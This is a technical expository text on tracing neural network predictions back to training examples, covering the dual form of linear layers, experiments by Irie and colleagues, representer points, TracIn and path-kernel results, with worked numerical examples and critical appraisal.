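Among the 500 highest-scoring events, Irie and colleagues found no clear sign that the latest ones mattered more. Their times were spread out and noisy, even though one might expect recent keys to match a query best, since the lower layers that produced them were closest to their final state.

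### Matches that mislead

In one example from Irie and colleagues, the network correctly classifies a test image of a "6". The sixes in the training set receive high attention weights in all three layers, and the totals favour class 6, but some zeros score as high as the sixes or higher and appear among the top matches. Someone who looked only at the top matches could conclude that the network had nearly read the digit as a zero. Irie and colleagues report that in many cases the highest-scoring images come from the wrong class although the prediction is right.

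One particular image of a "0" often appears among the top three matches in different experiments. Irie and colleagues suggest that this is because it overlaps with many other images. A dot product grows with the lengths of the two vectors as well as with their similarity in direction, so a large, bright image has an advantage with almost any query. For example, if the query is the four-pixel image q = (1, 0.5, 0, 0), an exact copy of it in the training set gets an attention weight of 1.25, but a uniformly bright image, (1, 1, 1, 1), gets 1.5.

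Dividing each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors removes this advantage. The copy then scores 1 and the bright image about 0.67. But the normalised score is no longer the coefficient that multiplies the error signal in the sum. If the two training images had equal error signals, the bright one would shift the layer's output more. The raw dot product is therefore the right score for tracing what moved the output, while the normalised score is right for finding training images that look like the test image.

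Repetition can also distort a ranking. Each MNIST image appears about six times in the record, with the same key each time in the first layer, so the top 500 events that Irie and colleagues plotted for each class represent only about 80 distinct images in that layer. In later layers, one image can appear several times with different weights, and a single score per image requires adding up those weights.

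### Clothes and digits in one network

Irie and colleagues next trained the same architecture on two datasets together. The second, Fashion-MNIST, consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network kept ten outputs, so each stood for both a digit and a clothing class. Output 9, for example, meant both "9" and "ankle boot". After 5,000 steps, the network reached 97% accuracy on the digits and 87% on the clothes.

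For a test picture of an ankle boot, the top matches in the first layer are mostly other ankle boots. MNIST digits also get high weights in the second and third layers, and the third layer's top three matches include some, one of them a "9". Since boots and nines must produce the same output, it makes sense that the network gives them similar hidden vectors. Coats have the largest total weight in the first layer, where only pixels count, but the score of the correct class rises in the later layers.

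Two further examples in the appendix show how much the readings vary. The top matches for a dress include no digits, but those for a sandal include a "5", the digit that shares output 5 with sandals. The network classifies the sandal correctly, even though a different class has the largest total. Irie and colleagues use the sandal to illustrate the limits of analysing attention weights alone.

### From 97% to 45%

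In another experiment, the network trained for 3,000 steps on the digits and then 3,000 on the clothes. It ended with 85% accuracy on the clothes, but its accuracy on the digits fell from 97% to 45%, a loss called catastrophic forgetting.

As in the three-example layer, deleting the later pairs would undo the damage, but here that means deleting the clothing pairs from every layer. If we deleted them only from the last layer, the lower layers would still produce altered queries. The trained network does not filter out these pairs, and Irie and colleagues found that test digits attended strongly to clothing images.

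The main example is a clearly written "1" that the network reads as a "3". In the first layer, training images of ones receive high weights, but so do images of dresses, probably because both are upright shapes in the middle of the picture. Dresses have the label 3. In the second layer, the attention spreads further across the two datasets, and in the third, the dress class has the largest total weight. Training on dresses raised output 3 for inputs that resemble them, so a query that closely matches them is likely to get a high score for 3.

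Irie and colleagues write that this "may explain" the mistake, and they are right to be cautious, because the attention weights show only which images the query matched. Confirming the explanation would require multiplying the weights by the error signals and checking that the dresses' terms add up to a higher score for output 3 than for output 1. The appendix has plots for a second digit, a "7" that the network still classifies correctly after training on clothes, but Irie and colleagues don't report how often dominant clothing totals coincide with misread digits.

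### Warships and fables

For text, Irie and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a state vector forward. They recorded the input to the single linear layer that computes all of the LSTM's internal signals. This input combines the current token's vector with the state from the preceding tokens, so each key contains information about the context as well as the token. They trained one model on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with about two million words, and another on the characters of a small edition of *Aesop's Fables*. At test time, the query was the layer's input at the last token of a short passage. They added up all the attention weights for each position in the training text and looked at the passages with the highest sums.

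One query came from the word "principal" in a sentence about an ironclad warship's main role. The three best matches were "main", "secondary" and "primary", all in sentences that begin with "Her" and describe the armament of other warships. Irie and colleagues searched by hand for a sentence with the same structure on another subject and found one about the singer Nina Simone and "Her first hit song". That sentence was not among the top matches, which they take as a sign that the attention depends on context.

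In the other examples, the query and its matches usually share a phrase. A query at "contribution", in a passage about a painter, matched three sentences containing "for his contribution", about the actor Laurence Olivier, a police consultant in Singapore and an early chatbot. In the fables, a wolf running away as fast as his legs would carry him matched a hare, a stork and a mule, each doing something "as fast as he could". Some matches are narrower than the shared concepts the method looks for. The character-level model matched "a little distance" with "a single day", "a single dog" and "a single drop", apparently because each phrase has an adjective followed by a word that starts with d.

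These six examples are hand-picked, and one of the queries comes from the training text itself. Irie and colleagues describe all their examples as interesting and intuitive, but they don't measure how often a randomly chosen query produces sensible matches or compare their method with a simpler tool such as a text search. The repeated phrases suggest that a text search would find some of the same passages. The warship example is stronger, since the four matching words differ. Irie and colleagues specify plain stochastic gradient descent only for the image classifiers. If an optimizer such as Adam trained the language models, the dot products would still measure similarity but would not be the exact coefficients of the error signals.

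### The size of the record

The digit classifier's training record is much larger than its weights, which take up 5 megabytes. Each training event has three keys, containing 784, 800 and 800 numbers, or roughly 2,400 in total. At 4 bytes per number, the keys for 384,000 events take up about 3.7 gigabytes. The error signals, with 1,610 numbers per event, would add 2.5 gigabytes.

If two events share a key, one can, without loss, store the key once with the sum of their error signals, because both terms have the same attention weight. In the first layer, this reduces 384,000 pairs to at most 60,000. In later layers, an image's key changes from pass to pass, so this saves nothing.

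For a large language model, Irie and colleagues estimate the storage for one self-attention layer of the largest version of GPT-3, which has vectors of about 12,000 numbers and trained on 300 billion tokens:

300 billion × 12,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 14 petabytes.

The estimate of 14 petabytes (14 million gigabytes) counts only the keys. The query, key and value projections receive the same input, so they can share one set of keys. But each has its own error signals, and storing all three sets would add roughly three times the space the keys take. Every further layer needs its own record. Irie and colleagues call 14 petabytes "huge, but not infeasible" and expect cheaper hardware to make larger models feasible.

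They also describe a way to avoid most of the storage. If a training run is reproducible, a researcher can train the model once, compute the test queries, and then train it again from the same starting point. During the second run, a program compares each new key with the queries and keeps only the top matches and the totals. This replaces petabytes of storage with a second training run. The queries must be ready before that run begins, so a question that comes up afterwards requires a third run. The second run must also process the same batches in the same order with the same random choices, because any deviation changes the later keys and error signals.

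As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these readings or a larger run of the same kind. Later work has used the duality for other purposes. For example, *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) uses it to explain how a transformer learns from examples in its prompt, with keys and values that come from the prompt instead of a training record.

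In the largest related experiment, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, including Irie, stored the pairs to build a different kind of network (*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, 2026). They replaced the dot product with stronger similarity measures, so no fixed-size matrix can substitute for the stored pairs. They trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs. Irie and colleagues had left CIFAR-10 out of their 2022 experiments because their small networks did not get above 50% accuracy on it.

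Fifty passes through 50,000 images give each layer 2.5 million key-value pairs. Each key and each value contains 3,072 numbers, so at 4 bytes per number, one hidden layer's memory takes up about 61 gigabytes. Schlegel and colleagues call this kind of growth "generally prohibitive". But their layers outperformed ordinary ones trained with plain gradient descent or Adam, which supports the earlier remark that a large memory helps only if the retrieval mechanism can exploit it. The experiments measure accuracy and speed of learning but do not repeat the 2022 analysis of which training examples a prediction draws on.

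They propose two ways to keep the memory small. Under weight decay the oldest pairs fade, so a program could delete those whose remaining weight is negligible. Alternatively, the layer can store a new pair only if its key is far enough from all existing keys, and otherwise adjust the stored pairs by ordinary training. In a test with a single pass through CIFAR-10, the second method kept accuracy high with a small fraction of the pairs. It would be less useful as a record of training, because a stored pair no longer belongs to one training event once later examples have adjusted it. Deleting faded pairs would suit the dual form of an ordinary layer better, because each remaining pair can still be traced to its source and the error in the sum stays small as long as the deleted terms are small in total.

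## Adding the error signals: signed contributions and representer points

In each term of the dual form, the error signal determines which outputs a match raises or lowers, and by how much. To turn the term into a single number, one first has to choose what to explain. Let u be a direction in the space of the layer's outputs. For a single output, u has a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The signed contribution of training event t is then

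c_t = (x_t · q)(e_t · u),

and the contributions add up exactly to what training changed in that direction:

u · y = u · W₀q + Σ_t c_t.

The three-example layer, with the query q = (2, 1), shows how much the attention weights leave out.

| Training key | Attention weight | Attention weight × length of error signal | Contribution to first output | Contribution to second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
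| x₁ | 2 | 1.00 | +1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1.68 | −0.75 | +1.5 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0.28 | +0.125 | +0.25 |

The second example has the largest attention weight but lowers the first output. The first example contributes most to the first output and nothing to the second output.

For a classifier, the most useful direction u is often the difference between two class scores, with a 1 for one class and a −1 for the other. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves a softmax classifier's probabilities unchanged, so only differences affect the prediction. In the small layer, the second output exceeds the first by 1.375, and the three examples contribute −1, +2.25 and +0.125 to this difference.

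### Signs in the last layer of a classifier

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The error signal at the last layer is η times the difference between the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the others) and the predicted probabilities. If the network gives a training image of a "6" a probability of 0.7 for the correct class, that training step raises the score for 6 by 0.3η per unit of attention weight and lowers the other nine scores by 0.3η in total. Every training image of another digit lowers the score for 6. When the layer's inputs come from a ReLU, the attention weights can't be negative, so the sign of a contribution to a class score depends only on the training image's label.

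If Irie and colleagues trained their network on this loss, that would explain the test image of a "6" that they found to match many zeros. The zeros would lower the score for 6, but only slightly once the network had learned to classify them.

Irie and colleagues tried weighting by the length of the error signal, and losing the signs may have spoiled the attempt. Suppose the network gives a training image of a "0" probabilities of 0.4 for class 0 and 0.6 for class 6, and gives an image of a "6" probabilities of 0.6 for class 0 and 0.4 for class 6. The error signals for classes 0 and 6 are then +0.6η and −0.6η for the first image, and −0.6η and +0.6η for the second. If a test image resembles both equally, their contributions cancel, but their length-weighted scores add up because the two error signals have the same length. Weighting by length also favours images that the network found difficult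 and events from early in training, when errors were large, whichever way they moved the score.

Recording the signs takes little storage in the last layer. Each training event in the digit classifier has a key of 800 numbers there but an error signal of only ten, and the error signals for the whole run take about 15 megabytes. Totals by class take even less space. For each class, a program can add up the outer products e_t ⊗ x_t of the training events instead of their keys. This gives one matrix per class, and these matrices plus W₀ sum to the trained layer. Multiplying a class's matrix by the query gives that class's exact contribution to all ten scores. For the network that learned digits and then clothes, twenty matrices of 8,000 numbers each would have been enough to check whether the dresses raised the score for 3 above the score for 1.

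### The representer theorem

The kernel perceptron's sum over training examples follows from its update rule. One can also derive such a sum from what a finished model minimises, without knowing how it trained. Results of this kind are called representer theorems, and Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola published a general version in 2001. It concerns a model that minimises a loss on n training examples plus a penalty that increases with the size of the model's weights. For a kernel K, the model's prediction must have the form

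f(q) = Σ_i α_i K(x_i, q).

The proof is easiest to follow with the ordinary dot product. Any weight vector w is the sum of a linear combination of the training inputs and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder's dot product with every training input is zero, so it doesn't affect the training predictions or the loss. But a nonzero remainder makes w longer, which increases the penalty, so the remainder must be zero in any minimiser.

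This theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks. It assumes that the features are fixed in advance and that training has found a global minimum, which is rarely feasible for a network. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version that needs neither assumption. Let W be the matrix of the last layer and f_i the vector that enters it for training example i. The training objective is

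(1/n) Σ_i L_i + λ‖W‖²,

where L_i is the loss on example i, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a positive constant. If the gradient of this objective with respect to W is zero, then

(1/n) Σ_i δ_i ⊗ f_i + 2λW = 0.

Solving for W and multiplying by a query gives

W q = Σ_i (f_i · q) α_i, with α_i = −δ_i / (2λn).

The term (f_i · q) α_i is the representer value of example i. It has one entry per class. Yeh and colleagues call an example excitatory for a class if the entry for that class is positive and inhibitory if it is negative.

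The proof requires only the L2 penalty and a zero gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, W. The loss need not be at a minimum, and the lower layers can have any weights. Without the penalty, the equation would no longer determine W. The penalty also means that some training errors must remain, because W would be zero if every δ_i were zero. A later paper, *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High Dimensional Models*, extends the theorem to penalties that produce sparse or low-rank weights.

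If we train the layer on the same three examples to the exact minimum with λ = 1/6, then 2λn equals 1 and each α_i is the vector from the final output to the target.

| Training example | Final output | α_i | Representer value for q = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0.375, 0.125) | (0.625, −0.125) | (1.25, −0.25) |
| x₂ | (0.25, 0.75) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.75, 0.75) |
| x₃ | (−0.125, 0.625) | (0.125, 0.375) | (0.125, 0.375) |

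The values sum to the layer's output, (0.625, 0.875). The signs for the first output are the same as in the dual form of the single-pass run, though this trained layer has different weights.

### From the training record to the representer values

The representer values look like the dual form with one pair per example instead of one per event, and without W₀. Weight decay accounts for both differences. A gradient step on the penalised objective multiplies the existing weights by r = 1 − 2ηλ and adds −(η/n) δ_i ⊗ f_i for each training example. Suppose training reaches a point where all gradients are zero and continues there, with the whole training set in every step. The features and raw gradients no longer change, so example i adds the same pair again and again. A pair it added j steps ago has shrunk by r^j. After many steps, the values of its pairs sum to

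−(η/n) δ_i (1 + r + r² + …) = −(η/n) δ_i / (2ηλ) = −δ_i / (2λn).

The learning rate cancels, leaving exactly α_i, while W₀ and all the pairs from before the stationary point shrink toward zero. In the small example, with η = 0.1, they fall to about 3% of their size after 100 further steps. With λ = 0.001, which Yeh and colleagues used in one of their experiments, reducing them to 1% would take about 23,000 steps.

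Few training runs stay at one point that long, and with minibatches the weights keep fluctuating. Yeh and colleagues therefore finish by training the last layer alone with a more exact optimiser. The equation for W then holds immediately, however much of the earlier pairs remains in the training record. Both decompositions reproduce the same matrix, but they can assign credit differently. For example, an image that the network fit poorly at first and later learned perfectly has large error signals in the record but a representer value close to zero.

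In return, nobody has to record anything during training, because one pass of the training set through the finished network gives all the features and errors. This also makes it possible to analyse a model that someone else has trained, after refitting its last layer. Yeh and colleagues keep the network's lower layers and refit the last one with the L2 penalty, using the network's own outputs as targets instead of the labels. They tried this on VGG-16, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10. The refitted copy's probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the original's on both training and test images, and the whole procedure took less than a minute. In principle, they can treat a hidden ReLU layer the same way, by refitting it to reproduce its own activations.

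### Flipped labels, antelopes and seconds per image

The first experiment simulated a person checking a badly labelled dataset. Yeh and colleagues took the cars and horses from CIFAR-10, flipped 40% of the labels and trained a logistic regression, a single-layer linear classifier. It classified only 55% of the test images correctly. The simulated checker then went through the training images in order of importance, corrected any wrong labels and retrained the model. Ordering the images by the size of α_i for their given label uncovered as many wrong labels as ordering them by influence functions, which estimate the effect of changing one training example's weight. The α_i ordering led to higher test accuracy than influence functions did, and both orderings beat a random one.

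This tests only the error-signal part of the representer value, because the ordering doesn't involve a test image or a dot product. In two-class logistic regression, the size of α_i increases with the loss on the image, so checking the images with the highest loss first would give the same order.

The antelope example illustrates the full method better. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, another image classifier, on a dataset of animal photographs. It misclassified 15 of the 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for the antelope class. These four photographs contain antelopes, but their labels name another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues conclude that such labels taught the network to suppress the antelope class when a small antelope appears beside something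 larger. The network also classified one of the four images as a deer, and it misclassified eight antelopes in the training set, six of them as deer.

The explanation is plausible, and it suggests cleaning those labels or allowing several labels per image. However, Yeh and colleagues did not remove the four images and retrain the network to see whether it would then classify the misclassified antelopes correctly. They also don't report how these images rank for the 166 antelopes that the network got right. If the four are strongly inhibitory for those too, they can't explain why the network got only the others wrong.

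In other examples, the most excitatory images show the same animal as the test image, and the most inhibitory ones show similar-looking species, such as elephants and zebras when the test image is a rhinoceros. For a model trained directly on labels, much of this pattern follows from the signs of the cross-entropy errors. The signs are less constrained for the refitted copy, because α_i depends on the gap between the original's probability and the copy's. But the penalty tends to make the copy less confident than the original, so similar signs are likely.

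The clearest advantage of representer values is speed. On CIFAR-10, after a one-time refit that took 7 seconds, scoring the training set for one test image took 0.10 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. On the animal photographs, scoring took 0.19 seconds with representer values and 173 seconds with influence functions. Influence functions also returned exactly zero for every training image in more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test cases, a numerical failure that representer values avoided.

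### The copy and the class

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, raised two objections. The first is that the method explains the refitted copy rather than the original model, and that the explanation changes with the strength of the penalty. When they ran the method on one CIFAR-10 test image with four values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.1, three different training images ranked first.

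The near-perfect correlation between the outputs of the copy and the original does not resolve this. In a refitted copy, each coefficient is a small gap between two nearly equal probabilities, divided by a multiple of λ. A weaker penalty shrinks the gaps, but the division magnifies them, so copies with almost the same outputs can have quite different coefficients. The three-example layer is similarly unstable. Reducing λ from 1/6 to 1/60 changes the representer values for the first output from 1.25, −0.75 and 0.125 to about 7.7, −9.7 and 2.9. Their sum rises only from 0.63 to 0.94, but the value with the largest magnitude now belongs to x₂ instead of x₁.

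The second objection is that the test image often has little effect on the ranking. Sui and colleagues show four CIFAR-10 test images that the network put in the same class, and all four had the same top three training images in the same order. Images of one class have similar representations by the last layer, so a given training image has a similar dot product with each of them. The errors vary far more, since most training images have errors near zero and a few have large ones, so the ranking mostly follows the errors. Four training images that are inhibitory for twelve different antelopes also fit this description, although there the images at least had something relevant in common.

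Sui and colleagues propose an alternative that works on the original weights. They move the last layer's weights a small step from their trained values, to a point where the loss is slightly higher. A Taylor expansion of the gradient around that point then expresses the trained weights as the nearby weights plus a correction, which is a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes its gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The rankings now differ between test images of the same class and stay stable when the step size changes. In a label-repair test on cars and horses, the method found about 3% more of the mislabelled images than the original method.

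The drawback is that the decomposition assigns very little to individual examples. The nearby weights make up almost the whole layer, and Sui and colleagues divide their output equally among all n training examples. Equal shares cannot affect a ranking, so the order depends entirely on the small correction. This makes the method closely related to influence functions, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, and it no longer accounts for how the weights reached their values.

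### Errors at the end or errors throughout

Two of the original authors, Yeh and Ravikumar, later helped test representer points against other scores. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) list properties that a score for training examples should have. For instance, an example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other prediction. They prove that a score with five such properties must have the form α_i K(x_i, q), where α_i is a weight that belongs to the training example alone and K is a kernel that compares the example with the query.

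A signed contribution from a single training event has this form. An image's total over several passes also has it if the image's key stays the same. If the key changes from pass to pass, as it does above the first layer, the total is a sum of different products.

Tsai and colleagues compare two ways to compute the weight α_i, using either errors at the end of training or errors summed throughout it. Their "tracking representers" sum the error signals an example produced each time it appeared in a batch. Combining these sums with the last layer's dot product gives the dual form, except that each example's final feature vector replaces all its earlier keys. The scores therefore no longer add up exactly to the output, but the record needs only one running sum per training example.

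They tested the scores by removing up to 10% of the training set, starting with the examples that had the most negative scores for a test input, and retraining. If the scores are good, the model's output for that input should rise. The networks were small convolutional classifiers with two classes and about 6,000 training examples per class. The table gives the average rise.

| Dataset | Representer points | Tracked errors, last layer | Random removal |
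|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.51 | 3.44 | −0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| Toxic comments | 0.37 | 1.34 | 0.15 |
| AG News | 0.86 | 2.14 | 0.19 |

Tracking did better on all four datasets, most clearly on the two with text. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the loss is nearly flat by the end of training, so the remaining errors contain little information. Tracked errors also did better than errors from the end of training in a second comparison on the image datasets, which used a similarity measure based on all the layers. This is a good reason to keep the error signals when the training run can be recorded. The test did not measure whether storing the earlier keys as well would have improved the scores further.

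### Cancellation in late layers

Signed contributions can be large and still nearly cancel, as they do for the first output of the three-example layer. In a real run with hundreds of thousands of events, we may learn little about the net result from a few top contributors.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, measured this effect in the weights. For each layer, they summed the lengths of all the training examples' gradients, each multiplied by the learning rate, and divided the total by the distance the weights moved. A high ratio means the examples' updates mostly cancelled one another. They also scored training examples with TracIn, which compares a training example's gradient with a test example's at several saved checkpoints. In a single linear layer, the score at one checkpoint amounts to a signed contribution, with u as the direction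 that lowers the test example's loss.

Their first network was a small convolutional classifier of news articles. They removed the training articles with the strongest positive or negative scores and retrained the network. Removing articles with positive scores should lower the network's output for the correct class, and removing those with negative scores should raise it.

| Layer used for scoring | Cancellation ratio | Average similarity of two examples' gradients | Change after removing positive examples | Change after removing negative examples |
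|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | 0.035 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | 0.075 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.21 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |

The last layer did badly, and removing the examples it marked as harmful made the prediction slightly worse. Biases were worse still, with a ratio of 16,789 compared with 2,555 for the other weights. Every training event contributes to every query through the bias, however little the two have in common. When Yeh and colleagues left out the 102 bias parameters, the drop after removing positive examples grew from 0.036 to 0.065, and the rise after removing negative ones grew from 0.011 to 0.046. Listing the bias separately in a table of signed contributions would make sense.

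The decomposition is still correct, since the opposing terms are in the sum. A removal test measures something different, because the remaining examples produce new error signals when the network trains again. Cancellation may not be the whole explanation, since the ratios in the table differ by less than a factor of two and the third layer's ratio is higher than the last layer's.

Another likely cause, which Sui and colleagues identified, is that the rankings hardly depend on the test input. Yeh and colleagues looked for this in a BERT transformer they had fine-tuned to recognise toxic comments. On average, 49 of the 100 training comments with the highest last-layer scores were also in the top 100 by training error alone, but only 22 were in the top 100 by similarity. One training comment had one of the 20 most positive or 20 most negative scores for 39 out of 40 test comments. The scores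 improved considerably when they replaced the last layer's dot product with TF-IDF, a simple measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight.

They also included representer points in the removal tests on this model. Removing between 10 and 100 positive examples out of 50,000 changed the score for the correct class by an average of −0.008, barely distinguishable from zero, and removing negative ones raised it by 0.021. With TracIn on the word embeddings, the changes were −0.100 and +0.149. The gap between the two methods was similar on news articles. For a second language model, RoBERTa, it was much smaller and within the noise. All these models are classifiers trained as a whole, and Yeh and colleagues caution that the result may not hold if only the last layer is fine-tuned or if the model generates text.

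The word embeddings work so well, even though their attention weights register only whether two tokens are the same, because the rest of the score comes from the error signals. These have passed back through all the layers above and depend on the whole sentence. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with the word "not" in sentence pairs that a model had to judge for logical consistency. The attention weight is 1 in all three of the following comparisons, but the dot product of the two gradients for "not" varies. It was 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", which have the same label. It was −0.12 between the first sentence and "I do not hate burying myself in books", which has the opposite label, and −0.05 between the first sentence and one with "not only", where the word negates nothing.

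## From one layer to the whole network

A linear layer's effect on a prediction depends on the nonlinear functions and trained layers above it. It also depends on the layers below, which compute its query and were trained on the same examples. The dual form can therefore be exact for one layer and still mislead readers about how a training example affected the model.

A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output is enough to show this. Let the hidden layer's matrix W have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let the output be v · h, where h is the hidden vector and v = (1, 2). The training input x = (2, −1) has hidden vector (2, 1) and output 4. The test input q = (1, 3) has hidden vector (1, 4) and output 9. Suppose the target for x is 5, the loss is half the squared distance, and η is 0.1, which is deliberately large. One step on x changes v to (1.2, 2.1) and the rows of W to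 (1.2, −0.1) and (1.4, 0.8). The hidden vector for q becomes (0.9, 3.8), and its output becomes 9.06.

The training step on x raised the output for q by only 0.06, from 9 to 9.06. The dual form of the last layer splits 9.06 into 8.5 from the initial weights and 0.56 from the training example. The initial weights contribute 8.5 instead of 9 because the step also changed the hidden layer, which made both entries of the query's hidden vector smaller. The training example caused this loss of 0.5, but the last layer's dual form includes it in the initial weights' share.

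### The gradient inner product, layer by layer

To include the changes in every layer, we can estimate how much a small training step on one example would change the loss on a test example. If the step changes the weights by −η times the training example's gradient, the test loss changes by approximately −η times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. This dot product, taken over all the parameters, is called the gradient inner product.

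For one linear layer it has a simple form. The training gradient is δ_t ⊗ x_t. The test gradient is δ ⊗ q, where δ is the raw gradient that backpropagation computes at this layer for the test example's loss. Multiplying matching entries of the two matrices and adding up the products gives

Σ_i Σ_j (δ_t)_i (x_t)_j δ_i q_j = (x_t · q)(δ_t · δ).

The first factor is the attention weight. The second is the similarity of the backward signals, which is positive if moving the layer's output in the same direction would tend to lower both losses. If u = −δ, the direction that lowers the test loss fastest, the signed contribution is η times the product of the two factors, because e_t · u = η (δ_t · δ).

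The backward signal also accounts for the layers above, but only approximately, because δ treats them all as a single linear function. The layers below enter through the sum over layers:

Σ_l (x_t^l · q^l)(δ_t^l · δ^l),

where l numbers the linear layers. A bias adds δ_t · δ without an attention weight, and parameters such as those of normalisation layers add dot products that do not factor in this way.

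One can also take gradients of the model's output instead of its loss, by starting backpropagation from the output. In the small network before the step, this gives:

| Layer | Attention weight | Similarity of backward signals | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | −1 | 5 | −5 |
| Output | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Whole network | | | 1 |

The two inputs point in opposing directions but have similar hidden vectors, so the layers' terms nearly cancel. The output for x was 1 too low, so the predicted change for q is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. The last layer alone would predict 0.6. The actual change was 0.06, which differs from the predicted 0.1 because the step was large. With η = 0.01, the predicted change would be 0.01 and the actual change 0.0096.

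In a language model, where a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens, the inner product for a layer is a sum over all pairs of a training token s and a test token r:

Σ_s Σ_r (x_s · q_r)(δ_s · δ_r).

A training document of 1,000 tokens and a test text of 200 tokens form 200,000 token pairs in every layer. A program can go through the pairs, or it can sum each text's outer products into a matrix and compare the two matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the first method takes about 1.6 billion multiplications and the second about 20 billion. The second method takes fewer once both texts are longer than about 4,000 tokens. The first method also shows which training tokens matched which test tokens, whereas the second gives only the total.

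### Domingos's path kernel

The gradient inner product describes one small step at fixed weights. Domingos derived a formula for an entire training run by letting the learning rate go to zero. The weights then follow a smooth path, called gradient flow, with dw/dt = −∇L(w). For a model with one output y, the proof has four steps:

1. By the chain rule, the output for a query q changes at the rate dy/dt = ∇y(q) · dw/dt = −∇y(q) · ∇L, where all gradients are with respect to the weights.
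2. The loss is a sum over training examples, and the gradient of each example's loss is L′_i ∇y(x_i), where L′_i is the derivative of that loss with respect to the model's output. Therefore dy/dt = −Σ_i L′_i K_t(q, x_i), where K_t(q, x_i) = ∇y(q) · ∇y(x_i) is the tangent kernel at time t.
3. Integrating over the run gives y = y₀ − Σ_i ∫ L′_i K_t(q, x_i) dt, where y₀ is the untrained model's output for q.
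4. The path kernel K(q, x_i) is the integral of K_t(q, x_i) over the run. Multiplying and dividing each term by it gives y = Σ_i a_i K(q, x_i) + b, where a_i is the average of −L′_i weighted by the tangent kernel, and b = y₀.

For a linear model y = w · q, the gradient with respect to w is q, so the tangent kernel is x_i · q throughout training. The path kernel is this dot product times the length of the run. The coefficients become ordinary averages that no longer depend on the query, and the formula reduces to the dual form, with each example's error signals summed.

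Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) showed in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that with finite steps, the formula generally has an error of the order of the sum of the squared learning rates, because each step replaces the model with a linear approximation. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves the bound on this error. For linear regression, the error is zero at any learning rate, which agrees with the exactness of the dual form.

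The formula in step 4 has the form of a kernel machine, except that its coefficients and constant depend on the query. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark on the theorem. The dependence can produce odd coefficients. Suppose that −L′_i is 1 in the first half of training and 0.2 in the second, and that the tangent kernel integrates to 1 over the first half and −0.5 over the second. The coefficient, which is the kernel-weighted average of −L′_i, is then (1 − 0.1)/0.5 = 1.8, larger than the error ever was. If the two halves of the kernel cancelled exactly, the coefficient would be undefined.

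Courtois and colleagues find the query-dependent coefficients hard to interpret and prefer to stop at step 3. They point out that the proof shows the rate of change of the network's output is exactly a kernel machine at every moment. According to *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), it "remains a matter of discussion" whether path kernels describe a broader class of models than ordinary kernel machines.

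Domingos replies briefly in the slides of a talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, that the coefficients depend on the query "only through kernels". He also suggests moving the loss derivatives into the kernel, so that every coefficient is −1. Bell and colleagues object to a similar construction by other researchers because a kernel must be symmetric in its two inputs. The loss derivative is computed only for the training example, so swapping the two inputs changes the value.

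*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to training on random minibatches with SGD, momentum, RMSprop and Adam. The result describes the expected output over random choices of minibatches, not the output of a particular run, and has an error proportional to the learning rate. The proof assumes smooth networks, which excludes those with ReLUs.

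### The exact path kernel

Bell and colleagues remove the assumption of very small steps. A training step moves the weights from w_s to w_(s+1) in a straight line. The training gradients that determined the step belong to its starting point, so they stay fixed. The test gradient changes along the line, and integrating it accounts for the full change in the output:

y_(s+1) − y_s = −η Σ_i L′_i ∫₀¹ ∇y(q; w_s + τ(w_(s+1) − w_s)) · ∇y(x_i; w_s) dτ.

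The equation is exact by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it gives the right answer for the small network. Halfway through the step, v is (1.1, 2.05) and the query's hidden vector is (0.95, 3.9). In this example, the halfway values equal the averages over the step. Using them changes the last layer's term from 6 to 5.8 and the hidden layer's from −5 to −5.2. The new terms sum to 0.6, and multiplying by the learning rate gives the actual change of 0.06.

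Adding up all the steps gives an exact sum over training examples, but with one kernel machine per step. Bell and colleagues need two more conditions to combine these into a single kernel machine.

b is constant only if the untrained model gives the same output for every input. Setting the last layer's initial weights to zero achieves this. A classifier with ten classes then starts with a probability of 0.1 for each class, and b is log(0.1), about −2.3. With other starting weights, treating b as a constant makes the formula only approximate.

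The loss derivatives must also stay the same throughout training. They usually change, because an example's error shrinks as the network learns it. Bell and colleagues therefore treat the log-softmax, which turns class scores into logarithms of probabilities, as part of the model instead of the loss. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative is −1 for that class and 0 for the others at every step. They note that the reduction fails if the log-softmax is part of the loss or if the loss is squared error.

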